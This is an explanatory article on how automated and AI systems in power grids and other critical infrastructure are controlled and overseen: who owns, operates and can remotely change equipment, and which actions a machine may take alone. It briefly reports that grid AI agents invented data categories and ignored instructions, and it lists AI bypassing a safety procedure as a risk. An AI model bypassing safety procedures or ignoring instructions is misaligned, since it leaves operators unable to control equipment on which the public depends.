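# The oversight boundary in automated critical infrastructure: who controls it and who answers for it

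## What the oversight boundary is

Critical infrastructure is the equipment that other services depend on, such as power grids, waterworks, ports and freight networks. Companies, public bodies and households own it, and automatic systems operate a growing share of it. The oversight boundary is the line between what those systems may do on their own and what people must approve or supervise. Anyone who draws that line must also decide who can stop a machine and who answers for what it did. Much of the experience so far comes from electricity, because supply and demand have to match at every moment and some of the balancing happens too fast for a person to do.

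A household with solar panels shows the difficulty on a small scale. An inverter converts the panels' direct current to the alternating current that the house and the grid use. The household bought the inverter, but the manufacturer wrote its software and can often change it over the internet. A grid rule, which the household accepted when it applied for a connection, sets how far voltage and frequency may drift, and for how long, before the inverter must disconnect. Suppose the frequency leaves that band one afternoon and the inverter shuts off within a second or so. The inverter is applying limits set earlier, and no one in the house, at the manufacturer or at the grid company decides that afternoon to shut it off.

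Three parties each have some control over the inverter. The household can turn it off at a switch but usually cannot change the disconnection settings. The manufacturer can change them within the limits of the rule. The people who wrote the rule, who have probably never seen the device, chose the numbers that determined what it did.

A miller who owned and worked his own water wheel held title to it, ran it, opened and closed the sluice, had a duty to maintain it, and answered to his neighbours if it flooded their fields. Ownership brought these five things together for the miller, but with the inverter they are divided among several parties.

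| | Meaning | For the household inverter |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Legal ownership of the asset | The household |
| Operation | Running the asset day to day | The household in name; in practice the software runs unattended |
| Control | The power to start, limit or stop what the asset does | The manufacturer (software), the authors of the grid rule (limits) and the household (the switch) |
| Responsibility | A duty, fixed beforehand, to keep something in order | The installer for correct settings, the manufacturer for sound software, the household for keeping to its connection agreement |
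| Accountability | The duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences | Unclear until someone reads the contracts and the law |

"Owner" below means whoever holds title, and "operator" means the organisation that runs the asset. The individual at the desk is a "control-room operator".

### Control and oversight

Control is the most confusing term in the table because people use it for anything from a thermostat to a board of directors. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed management research and AI policy writing and found that authors often conflate control with oversight. They distinguish the two by timing and level. Control is operational and comes before or during an action, through means such as a software limit, a required human approval or a shutdown switch. Oversight either comes after the action or belongs to policy and governance, and it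 includes audits, incident reports, appeals and liability. Timing alone does not sort every case. They class adversarial testing before launch as oversight because it finds faults but relies on something else to fix them.

The practical point is that oversight prevents nothing unless it leads to a control. In the solar case the disconnection setting is a control. If the grid company reviews last month's disconnections, that is oversight. Suppose the review finds the settings too sensitive. The grid company then needs the manufacturer to send out new ones, and if it has no means of making the manufacturer do so, it has good oversight of a problem that it cannot fix. (The phrase "oversight boundary" follows everyday usage and covers both halves. Manheim and Homewood's own word for the pair is "supervision".)

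Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. When the machine is too fast for a person to supervise, only predefined limits can work. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which engineers limit by design because no driver could supervise it. Oversight needs someone who understands the system well enough to notice that it has failed.

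Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the line between control and oversight is not sharp. A human inspector who throws out faulty products at the end of an automated production line exercises oversight if the inspector and the line are treated as two systems, but is part of the control if they are treated as one. Manheim and Homewood say this choice is more than a matter of wording, and treat it as a management decision that somebody should write down. That seems right for infrastructure. If a grid company describes its monthly review as part of the control of the inverters, the review must meet a harder test, because it has to come soon enough to prevent the next failure.

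### The control loop and the kinds of automation

Automatic equipment works in a control loop. It measures something, computes a command, carries it out, and measures again. The inverter reads voltage and frequency, compares them with its settings, and opens a switch if they are out of range. The controller is the device or software that turns the measurements into a command.

People in control rooms go through much the same cycle. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, divides their work into making sense of alarms and forecasts, deciding between options, and taking action by switching equipment or dispatching generators. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports this scheme from a 2026 engineering conference. The scheme is useful because automation can take over part of the cycle. Software advises when it reads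 the data and suggests a decision, and acts when it also carries out that decision.

How the controller reaches its decision is a separate matter. In fixed-logic automation, an engineer writes the rule, such as to disconnect when the frequency stays above a set value for longer than a set time. Anyone who has the settings can work out what the controller will do with a given input, if it works as designed.

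A learned model gets its rule from data. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, defines machine learning as systems that improve from experience without explicit programming. Some learned models are easy to read, such as a decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions about, say, a transformer's sensor readings. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation, often give an answer with no usable explanation, so engineers must judge them largely by how they perform on test cases. ERCOT cites this opacity as one reason it has adopted AI slowly.

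An AI agent goes further and works towards a goal through several steps, choosing some of them as it goes. According to Khuhro, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has designed agents that follow the reasoning of a control-room operator. Such an agent fetches grid data, calls a conventional program that calculates power flows, looks for overloaded lines, and checks how much room the generators have. It then simulates equipment failures to check whether its recommendation would still hold. PNNL also found that the underlying language models produce data categories that do not exist and sometimes fail to follow instructions. It is hard to list in advance every sequence of steps an agent might take, so much depends on which tools and permissions it has.

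Among these kinds of automation, more complex logic does not necessarily bring more authority to act. The inverter has the simplest logic and disconnects without human approval, while PNNL's agent may run a long analysis and then only make a suggestion.

### What runs automatically now

Automatic systems have routinely made many of the power grid's operating decisions for decades, since long before anyone called them AI. Protection, the equipment that disconnects a faulty line or transformer before the fault damages it, works in a fraction of a second. For frequency control, devices at power stations respond to a change in frequency within seconds, and a central computer sends further corrections every few seconds. For market dispatch, software calculates how much each generator should produce, typically every five minutes, from the generators' price offers and the limits of the power lines.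 Control-room operators supervise all these systems and can intervene in the slower ones.

Old automation can still be hard to oversee. ERCOT's staff check the real-time market for abnormal prices, and they found that most such prices came from wrong input data to the dispatch software. Their rule-based check was slow and prone to error, and ERCOT acknowledged that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Manheim and Homewood regard detection as the basic requirement of all oversight, but ERCOT's detection was much slower than the dispatch software, which acts every few minutes on whatever data it receives.

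According to ERCOT's review, it was using machine learning only for forecasting in August 2025. One tool forecast the charge left in the grid's batteries, and another forecast large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary how much power they draw. Both tools averaged the results of seven kinds of model, forecast from two hours to a week ahead, and updated every hour. ERCOT was also developing a machine-learning tool to detect price errors. It listed language models that would advise control-room operators during an emergency only as a potential use. It named incomplete and scattered data, and staff with little training in these methods, as obstacles to doing more.

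At least one grid operator had already gone further by then. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, buys control energy (short-notice increases or decreases in generation) to correct differences between planned and actual supply and demand. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, describes an AI tool, the Optimizer, that forecasts how much of this energy Swissgrid will need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without human intervention. It began as decision support. Control-room staff who had activated control energy manually for decades were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, and between January and May 2025 it made the tool fully automatic. Control-room operators now regularly check the results, so on Manheim and Homewood's terms they have moved some way from control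 to oversight. Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, reports lower costs without giving a figure, and does not explain how an operator would halt the tool during an activation.

The other grid-company systems publicly described in 2026 mostly advise. The best documented is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Power companies must ask CAISO before they take equipment out of service, and it receives more than 700 new requests a day. Each night, agents built by the software company OATI analyse over 500 of the next day's outages in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Human reviewers keep the final authority. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, a notice for a conference session about the system, presents it as the arrival of real AI in grid operations after years of chatbots and forecasting.

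The figures come from Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, and measure speed, but not how often the agents miss a problem or how often reviewers overrule them. Both rates matter here because a reviewer who accepts every result has only nominal final authority.

Suppliers describe newer products in similar terms. Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants that diagnose faults, sort alarms and recommend actions while the plant's staff "always retain command". At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) prepare data for the studies that a new power plant needs before it can connect to the grid. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, AWS claims that this cut about two weeks of manual work to hours, and Duke's engineers make the final decisions. Because this is planning work, someone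 would have time to catch a mistake.

Most of the American government's effort is still at the research stage. The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme to speed up science with AI. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (DOE, 2026) names nearly 300 projects to develop and demonstrate such methods. For the grid, DOE wants decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme's funding covers tools for managing grid operations and supporting control-room operators in real time. PNNL, a DOE laboratory, leads 16 of the projects and contributes to 26 more, and its subjects include grid planning and operations (PNNL, 2026). Brookhaven Lab, also part of DOE, leads a $14 million project on foundation models for the grid, large general models that engineers can adapt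 to many tasks. PNNL is also testing decision aids with AWS in its own operating centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. None of these awards or tests shows that a machine has taken over a live grid decision. But a target of 100 times faster matters for the oversight boundary, because a person who has to approve each decision would soon become the slowest part of the process.

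AI that acts may be easier to find on the customer's side of the meter. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the policy research organisation RAND, discusses software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and software that moves electricity use to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, the building software more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. A count of AI in control rooms would exclude both kinds of software, as well as the household inverter.

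### Three questions with different answers

The problem is deciding what the machine may do alone, who can stop it, and who answers for the result. The first decision has more than two options, since a person may approve each action, supervise the system as it runs, or only set its rules.

For the Optimizer, the answer to all three questions is mainly Swissgrid, which developed it in-house, runs it and has the task of keeping the grid in balance. At CAISO, the supplier OATI built the agents and runs its AI products in its own data centres. CAISO's reviewers can reject a recommendation, but changing how the agents work, or keeping them available, depends at least partly on OATI. For the inverter, the answers involve several parties. The grid rule and the manufacturer's software determine what it may do on its own. The household can stop its own inverter, and the manufacturer may be able to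 stop every inverter it has sold.

Different people may set a machine's limits, be able to stop it, and answer for what it does. Whoever wrote the limits, perhaps years earlier, determined what the machine may do alone. Stopping it requires access and enough time to use that access. When a protection system opens a circuit in a fraction of a second, nobody can intervene, and only people who could have changed the settings beforehand could have prevented a wrong disconnection. Responsibility depends on contracts, regulation and court decisions, and may fall on a party that had neither the access nor the time to intervene.

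One simple solution is to make the owner or operator answer for everything. Government guidance leans that way. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), says that owners and operators must manage the risks of putting AI into operational technology. Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor or change physical equipment. The risks it lists include models that drift away from the process they describe and AI that bypasses a safety procedure. There is a decent case for this solution, because the owner is easy to find, chose to install the equipment, and can demand terms from its supplier.

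The case weakens when the owner cannot see what the machine did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey, but if a utility with an engineering department struggles to do this, a household has little chance. Philosophers and lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame, because nobody both understood the machine and could have changed it.

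Asking the three questions of each device separately can also miss effects that arise between devices. In RAND's simulations of a power grid, overall performance began to decline as more grid operators used AI, partly because operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those with it. Simple equipment can also cause such effects. If a hundred thousand inverters have the same setting and disconnect in the same second, each household can show that its own inverter followed the rule. The question of who could have stopped it then has to be put to whoever could see and change all the inverters at once.

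## Mapping who owns, operates and controls each part

To find out who could have kept a hundred thousand inverters from disconnecting together, an investigator has to know who had access to their settings. An asset register lists what a company owns and a network diagram shows which devices connect, but neither necessarily shows that a supplier can rewrite the software in equipment someone else owns. A control map records this, with one row for each control loop and columns naming the people and companies with power over it.

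### Six questions for every control loop

The easiest place to start is with physical actions. List every switch that can open, every pump or valve that can move and every generator or battery whose output can change, then work back to everything that can command it. Starting from a purchase list would miss some loops. A battery's automatic response to grid frequency, for instance, is software inside a device that appears on the list as one item. For each loop, note what it measures, what it does and how fast it acts, and then answer six questions:

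- Who owns the equipment? The answer is usually on an invoice or a lease. With rooftop panels it may be a leasing company and not the household.
- Who operates it day to day? A useful answer names whoever is on duty at three in the morning, which may be nobody.
- Who can change its settings? Count everyone who can install new software, because an update can alter many settings at once.
- Who can reach it remotely? Include the manufacturer's cloud service and any login that an installer created and never closed.
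- Who can order it to act? Find the contract or regulation that gives this power, and check how the order would arrive.
- Who can disconnect it? Note what else would lose power.

Paperwork is enough to establish who owns each part and who gives the orders. Who can change settings, connect remotely or disconnect the part needs to be tested, because a contract shows who is allowed to change a setting but not who is able to. If a vendor's contract ended last year and its login still works, the vendor belongs on the map. It also helps to record who can read each setting, since a party that cannot read it cannot notice a change.

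A large network has too many loops to list each separately, so identical devices can share a row. That row should include the number of devices and their combined power, because a login that reaches every inverter of a model matters much more than one that reaches a single inverter.

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a purchase can add a learned model to the map even if nobody planned to adopt one. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners and operators to keep an inventory of AI components and whatever relies on them, and to agree roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any company that integrates their products. They also advise asking whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor, and letting the operator control when its AI features are on.

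### Where AI enters an industrial network

Engineers usually draw industrial networks in layers, following a scheme called the Purdue model. Sensors and the devices that move equipment are at Level 0, and the local controllers that command them are at Level 1. Level 2 holds the screens and software for supervising one process, and Level 3 holds those for a whole site. The company's business systems occupy Levels 4 and 5.

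According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive machine-learning models typically work at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. At Level 1, a small pre-trained model in a local controller may balance loads or detect anomalies. Models at Level 2 check for early signs of equipment problems, and those at Level 3 predict maintenance needs. A language model in the business network may only reorganize documents.

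A model's level is a rough guide to how directly it can affect equipment, but an AI agent in the business network with permission to write to Level 1 controllers in effect operates at Level 1. The two agencies therefore prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. A person making the map should look for any connection from a higher level to a lower one and find out who can use it.

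The Purdue model also assumes that an operator secures the connections between levels, but rooftop solar often has no such operator. An inverter may connect to the manufacturer's servers through the household's Wi-Fi, bypassing every layer in between. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), written by the consultancy DNV for the European solar trade association SolarPower Europe, compares most rooftop systems to internet-connected consumer devices and concludes that many traditional industrial network designs do not apply to them.

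### Who may give orders on the North American grid

For large equipment, the column on orders is the easiest to fill in. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them in the United States. NERC registers companies by function, and each standard lists the functions it applies to. One company may hold several roles, and a power station's generator owner and generator operator may be different companies.

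Three roles carry most of the authority to give orders in real time. NERC calls such an order an operating instruction.

| Role | Task | What it may order | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Watches a wide area covering many companies | Whatever the area's reliability needs, including changes in output, line switching and cuts to customers' supply | Transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers |
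| Balancing authority | Keeps supply and demand matched in its area | Mainly more or less generation, and cuts to customers' supply in an emergency | Transmission operators, generator operators, distribution providers |
| Transmission operator | Keeps its lines within safe limits | Line switching, changes in output or voltage, and cuts to customers' supply | Balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers |

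A company may refuse the instruction only if it physically cannot carry it out, or if doing so would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It must then report that it cannot comply. Regulators can impose penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day.

These instructions go to the asset's registered operator, and an owner receives them only if it is also that operator. The generator owner has standing duties, such as setting the protection that disconnects the plant when voltage or frequency drifts. So at one power station, one company may have to obey an order to raise output while another is responsible for the setting that could shut the plant down a second later. To show this division, a map needs separate columns for owner and operator instead of a single column for "the utility".

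The register covers small equipment less completely than large equipment. In 2026 NERC extended registration to solar, wind and battery plants of roughly 20 megawatts or more that connect at 60,000 volts or above. A household inverter is far below that size. To turn off a neighbourhood's solar panels, a transmission operator can only instruct the local distribution company, which may be able to do so only by cutting power to the whole street.

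Manufacturers and software vendors have no role of their own in the register either. NERC's cybersecurity standards reach them through registered companies, which must be able to detect and cut off a vendor's remote session at their more important sites. That is a good rule, but it only works at sites that have a registered company.

### The Homeland Security framework

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the framework's five roles as cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. DHS considers each role across five areas of responsibility: securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying safely, and monitoring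 performance and impact.

The recommendations are sensible and quite general. DHS asks developers to test for failure modes and support independent assessments of higher-risk models. It asks cloud providers to check their supply chains. It asks owners and operators to keep strong cybersecurity controls around AI and to tell the public how they use it.

For a control map, the framework is useful mainly as a reminder to include the cloud provider and the developer, whom NERC's register leaves out. It does not identify who controls a given machine. Owners and operators share one role, so it cannot distinguish a company that owns a battery from another that runs it. Installers, aggregators and equipment manufacturers have no role of their own, although they often hold the remote access. The framework also gives no one the power to order another party to stop. Adoption was always voluntary, and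 Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that Alejandro Mayorkas, then Homeland Security Secretary, said adoption was up to companies.

The framework's official standing is now doubtful. According to Alston & Bird, DHS wrote it partly to complement Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The new administration didn't immediately remove the framework, which was still listed on CISA's *Partner AI Publications* page in March 2025. It probably survives as advice without an active policy behind it. Because it was never binding, a company that finds the checklist helpful can still use it.

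### Inverters that their makers can reach

Cloud-connected inverters are the clearest large-scale case of people or companies controlling equipment they do not own. In its analysis for SolarPower Europe, DNV assumed that anyone with remote access to an installation could start and stop it, change its operating points, upload new settings and replace its software. DNV acknowledges that this worst-case assumption will not fit every site, but based it on problems its staff found when assessing solar installations, including weak passwords and missing limits on what each user may do.

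DNV's simulations suggest that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts (GW) of capacity could have significant effects on Europe's grid, and more than a dozen manufacturers, Western and non-Western, each control well over that amount. The 3 GW threshold is plausible because continental Europe sizes its fastest reserves to cover a sudden loss of about that much. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told the German broadcaster DW that about 10 GW would be enough for major disruption. His members compete with Chinese suppliers, so he has an interest in stressing the risk, but his threshold is higher than DNV's.

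Geyer (2025), in *The hidden digital highways threatening critical solar PV infrastructure*, puts the European solar capacity potentially exposed through Chinese-made inverters at over 200 GW. The output from that capacity falls to zero at night, and no single company controls all of it. But Huawei and Sungrow together accounted for 55% of global inverter shipments in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in TaiyangNews' *US FCC Tightens Rules On Foreign Power Inverters*.

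Evidence that a manufacturer has used this power against a grid is much weaker. DW found no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The closest reported case elsewhere is from November 2024, when someone in China disabled solar inverters in the United States and other countries, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters in 2025. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were affected, and the episode led to a commercial dispute between the suppliers Deye and Sol-Ark. If the account is right, someone remotely shut down customers' equipment, but there is no sign of an attack on the grid.

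TechCentral's *Rogue communication devices allegedly found in Chinese inverters* (2025) carries a separate allegation from an agency report, in which two unnamed people describe unexplained communication equipment inside some devices. Utilities typically put a firewall between an inverter and its maker, and an undocumented radio could bypass it. Geyer points out that few details have emerged to corroborate the report.

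The break-ins on record took another route. pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) describes two that came through equipment from Western-aligned vendors. Attackers compromised 30 Polish solar plants in December 2025 through flaws in remote-access software, and a disruption in Denmark in 2023 began with Zyxel network gateways. The article argues that an inverter's country of origin hardly matters once an intruder is inside. That is right about intruders, but a manufacturer with its own login doesn't need to break in, nor does a government that can give the manufacturer orders. The remote-access column therefore has to cover both break-ins and access through the manufacturer.

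### What governments have restricted

Most of the restrictions of 2025 and 2026 govern which inverters people may buy, not who can access those already installed. In April 2026, the European Commission issued guidance to keep EU funds away from projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers, with a transition for projects already in the pipeline, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026), citing media reports, lists the affected countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The policy is still changing, and a September draft would target individual suppliers instead of whole countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk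 solar suppliers* (2026) reports that a month later, an expert group advising the Commission recommended restricting high-risk suppliers' components and software in every part of the solar market, down to plug-in panels.

In July 2026 the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), put foreign-produced inverters on its Covered List, which bars new models from receiving the authorisation they need for sale. It relied on a finding by national security agencies that remote connections could let foreign firms turn inverters off. In August a further notice from the FCC (2026) narrowed the entry to inverters that can feed the grid and accept a remote connection, wired or wireless.

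Inverter models that are already authorised may stay in use and on sale, and a waiver lets their makers send software updates until at least January 2029 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Stopping the updates would have left known security flaws open. But manufacturers can also use the updates to change what an installed inverter does.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much security matters in granting the exemptions. Stoel Rives' *It Happened* describes them as depending on a commitment to manufacture in the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) describes both a national security evaluation and a detailed plan to move production. The first approval went to GE Grid Solutions.

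Some measures apply to equipment that is already installed. Lithuania has banned remote Chinese access to the management systems of solar, wind and storage sites, pv magazine reports. Under this arrangement, according to SolarPower Europe, high-risk companies rely on third parties for remote maintenance and updates. SolarPower Europe recommends a similar EU-wide limit on control of large fleets from outside trusted jurisdictions. China apparently has a similar restriction. PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks* says that a 2019 law forbids remote control of devices in the country's networks.

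The other measure is Executive Order 14420, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, August 2026). It covers remote access and software as well as hardware. After certain findings, the Secretary of Energy may order owners to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they installed years ago, but must first consider the effect on reliability. Implementing rules are due by late December.

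The order excludes facilities used in local distribution, and the FCC's listing does not cover existing devices. A household inverter already installed in the United States therefore seems to fall outside both, and its manufacturer keeps whatever access it had.

### A battery with four parties

Suppose a warehouse company owns a 5-megawatt battery connected to a utility's local network. An aggregator, a firm that combines many small batteries and sells their services to the grid, decides when the battery charges. A software vendor wrote the controller's program and updates it over the internet. This division of roles is fairly ordinary.

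| Control loop | Owner | Who operates it | Who can change the setting | Who can reach it remotely | Who can order it to act | Who can disconnect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily charging and discharging | Warehouse | Aggregator | Aggregator, vendor | Aggregator, vendor | Aggregator | Warehouse, utility |
| Minimum charge kept for the warehouse's backup supply | Warehouse | Warehouse | Warehouse, vendor | Warehouse, vendor | Warehouse | Warehouse, utility |
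| Cap on power sent to the grid | Warehouse | Unattended | Utility, vendor | Utility, vendor | Utility | Warehouse, utility |
| **Automatic response to grid frequency** | **Warehouse** | **Unattended** | **Vendor only; the warehouse cannot view it** | **Vendor** | **Nobody in real time** | **Warehouse, utility** |
| Protection on the local power line | Utility | Utility | Utility | Utility | Utility | Utility |

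The problem is in the fourth row. When the grid's frequency dips, the battery supplies power within a second, and a setting controls how strongly it responds. The warehouse owns the battery but can't see or change this setting. The vendor can change it, and has the same access to 400 similar batteries totaling 2,000 megawatts.

Suppose the vendor sends out an update that makes the batteries respond more sharply. The warehouse notices nothing, and the aggregator may see slightly different earnings. The utility's record of the settings, which dates from the day the battery was connected, is now wrong. If the batteries overreact to a small disturbance the next week, the warehouse can switch off its own battery and lose its backup supply, but it has no reason to think it should. The utility can disconnect this battery, but probably not the other 399, many of which are on other companies' networks.

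At 5 megawatts, the battery is too small for NERC's register, so no transmission operator can send the warehouse or the vendor an operating instruction. Only the vendor could undo the change everywhere before the next disturbance, so the map should include the name and telephone number of someone there who can do it. The warehouse and the utility should be able to read the setting and see a dated log of every change. They could then notice that the battery no longer behaves as it did when they approved it, even without the power to change the setting.

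## Deciding which actions a machine may take alone

The warehouse's battery responds to a dip in frequency within a second, and waiting for someone to approve each response would make it useless. If the grid ran so short of power that a town had to lose its supply, most people would want a person to choose which one. These two actions differ in several ways, so testing for each difference separately helps.

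### Five tests

Time is the first factor to consider because it determines whether a human can approve the action. The time available for approval is the time until harm occurs minus the time the remedy takes to work. If a tank will overflow in ten minutes and its valve takes eight minutes to close, an operator has two minutes to notice the problem, understand it and decide.

Severity is the worst plausible result of a wrong action or of wrongly doing nothing. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a fictional example in which an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. A false alarm might lead the company to spend money replacing equipment too early, but engineers have a month to check the prediction. A controller that wrongly opens a dam's gates could drown people within the hour.

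Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action before it does serious harm. Timo Lindfors, who runs the network business of the IT supplier Advania, argues in ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa* that before AI changes an industrial network, it should present a plan for undoing the change. He would first give it tasks where people can contain any problems, then loosen the limits as it proves reliable. Lindfors knows of no Finnish industrial network where AI makes changes without human approval, so his advice isn't based on observing one. If the same software writes both the change and the plan for undoing it, both may contain the same mistake.

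The fourth test is how new the situation is. Sharma and Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that AI copes with ordinary variation because its training data includes such variation. In conditions that no rule covers, it may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. This test is hard to apply because a person or the machine must first recognise that the situation is new. Rough signs include readings outside the range of the training data, sensors that disagree, and several unrelated alarms at once. People also have trouble with new situations, since stress and information overload narrow their attention. Sharma and Pursiainen think people are still better at interpreting context and rethinking the problem, but doing so takes time. Novelty is therefore a good reason to involve a person only if the decision can wait a few minutes.

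The last test is whether the choice distributes harm among people. Cutting off either of two districts might save the grid equally well, and engineering measurements can't determine which should lose power. Sharma and Pursiainen want people in charge of trade-offs that need political, legal and ethical accountability. Engineers and officials can make these choices months ahead by deciding which circuits automatic equipment will cut first and which hospitals it must spare. The equipment then acts in a fraction of a second, without a person having to step in at the last moment.

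### A lost power station and an overloaded line

Suppose a power station producing 1,500 megawatts (MW) suddenly disconnects from a grid that runs at 50 Hz. Demand hasn't changed, so for a moment the remaining generators make up the shortfall from the energy stored in their rotation. This slows them down, and the grid's frequency falls with their speed. ENTSO-E's *Rate of Change of Frequency (ROCOF) withstand capability* (2017), guidance from the association of European transmission operators, gives a formula for how fast the fall begins. In simplified form it is:

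Initial rate of frequency change = ΔP × f0 / (2 × H × S)

- ΔP is the power lost, here 1,500 MW.
- f0 is the grid's normal frequency, here 50 Hz.
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds. It measures how long the rotating machines could supply their full rated power from their stored energy alone. Here it averages 4 seconds.
- S is the combined rating of the rotating machines still connected, here 30,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt.

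The result is 1,500 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in about 3.2 seconds. Automatic equipment on the continental European grid starts cutting off customers after a drop of roughly that size.

The formula contains a 2 because a machine's stored energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so losing 1% of the speed uses about 2% of the energy. In this example the machines store H × S, or 120,000 megawatt-seconds. Two per cent of that is 2,400 megawatt-seconds, which covers a 1,500 MW shortfall for 1.6 seconds. By then the frequency has fallen by 1%, or 0.5 Hz.

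The formula holds only for the first moment, before any controls act, and ENTSO-E describes the result as the theoretical maximum. The result is also an average for the whole grid. *Data-driven Localization and Estimation of Disturbance in the Interconnected Power System* (2018) points out that the generator nearest a disturbance may slow down before the disturbance affects the others. On a real grid, reserves start to respond within seconds and the frequency falls more slowly. But those reserves are automatic too, and a person who has just heard the alarm has not yet done anything to slow the fall.

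The time available is shrinking on many grids. Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters, which don't provide this inertia unless someone programs them to respond similarly. If inverters replaced half the rotating machines in the example, S would fall to 15,000 MVA and the frequency would drop by 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds. NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs White Paper* (2020) names Texas and Quebec as grids where falling inertia matters most, and concludes that they need equipment that injects energy faster.

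Lower inertia can also make an old setting dangerous. Britain used to have a protection setting that disconnected small generators when the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second, because such a fast change suggested that they had lost their link to the main grid. ENTSO-E notes that losing one large unit, of up to 1,800 MW, would commonly make the frequency change faster than that. Protection would then disconnect more generation when the grid was already short of it. The equipment would be following its rule correctly, but in a situation that its designers had not planned for.

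Operators usually have more time to respond to an overloaded power line. Suppose a line with a continuous rating of 1,000 MW has to carry 1,100 MW after a neighbouring line fails. The line heats up gradually, so its owner allows this load for 15 minutes. (Real limits depend on the line, the weather and the size of the overload.) Shifting 20 MW of generation a minute from one power station to another takes half that amount, 10 MW a minute, off the overloaded line. Removing the excess 100 MW therefore takes 10 minutes, which leaves the control-room operator about five minutes to decide.

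That is enough time to compare remedies and call the company that runs the other end of the line. But if the overload were 150 MW, the same remedy would take the whole 15 minutes and leave no time to decide. The control-room operator would then need a faster remedy, such as switching lines or cutting off customers.

The remaining tests also separate the two cases. A battery that injects power after the loss of a power station harms nobody and can stop a second later. Engineers plan for such losses, so the event is not new. Shifting generation to relieve a line is also reversible, although some companies earn less. Cutting off a neighbourhood puts the harm on particular people, and restoring power won't undo what happened to someone who depended on medical equipment.

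### Four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen, who work at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, define four oversight modes and match each to a set of tasks.

| Mode | What the person does | Tasks matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing during routine operation; the machine has preset safety constraints and a fallback | Routine operation, balancing a grid within milliseconds, stopping a cascading failure |
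| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before it happens | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and the points at which a decision must go to a person | Crisis management, disaster recovery and cyber warfare |

If the person does nothing, a machine with a human on the loop goes ahead, while a machine with a human in the loop waits for approval. For a hospital's supply, that could matter more than any difference in the software.

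Sharma and Pursiainen apply the modes mainly to robots. They would have a person supervise or approve the work of drones and other robots that inspect power lines, and take command in a large outage. In hospitals, they make human approval the default. For routine work on spacecraft, they accept full automation or supervision because signals take so long to arrive. This delay limits the time for human approval, much as falling frequency does on a grid.

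Sharma and Pursiainen built the framework from earlier research, the EU's AI Act and reports from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is a conceptual proposal that they did not test experimentally, so their work does not show whether companies that sort their tasks this way have fewer accidents.

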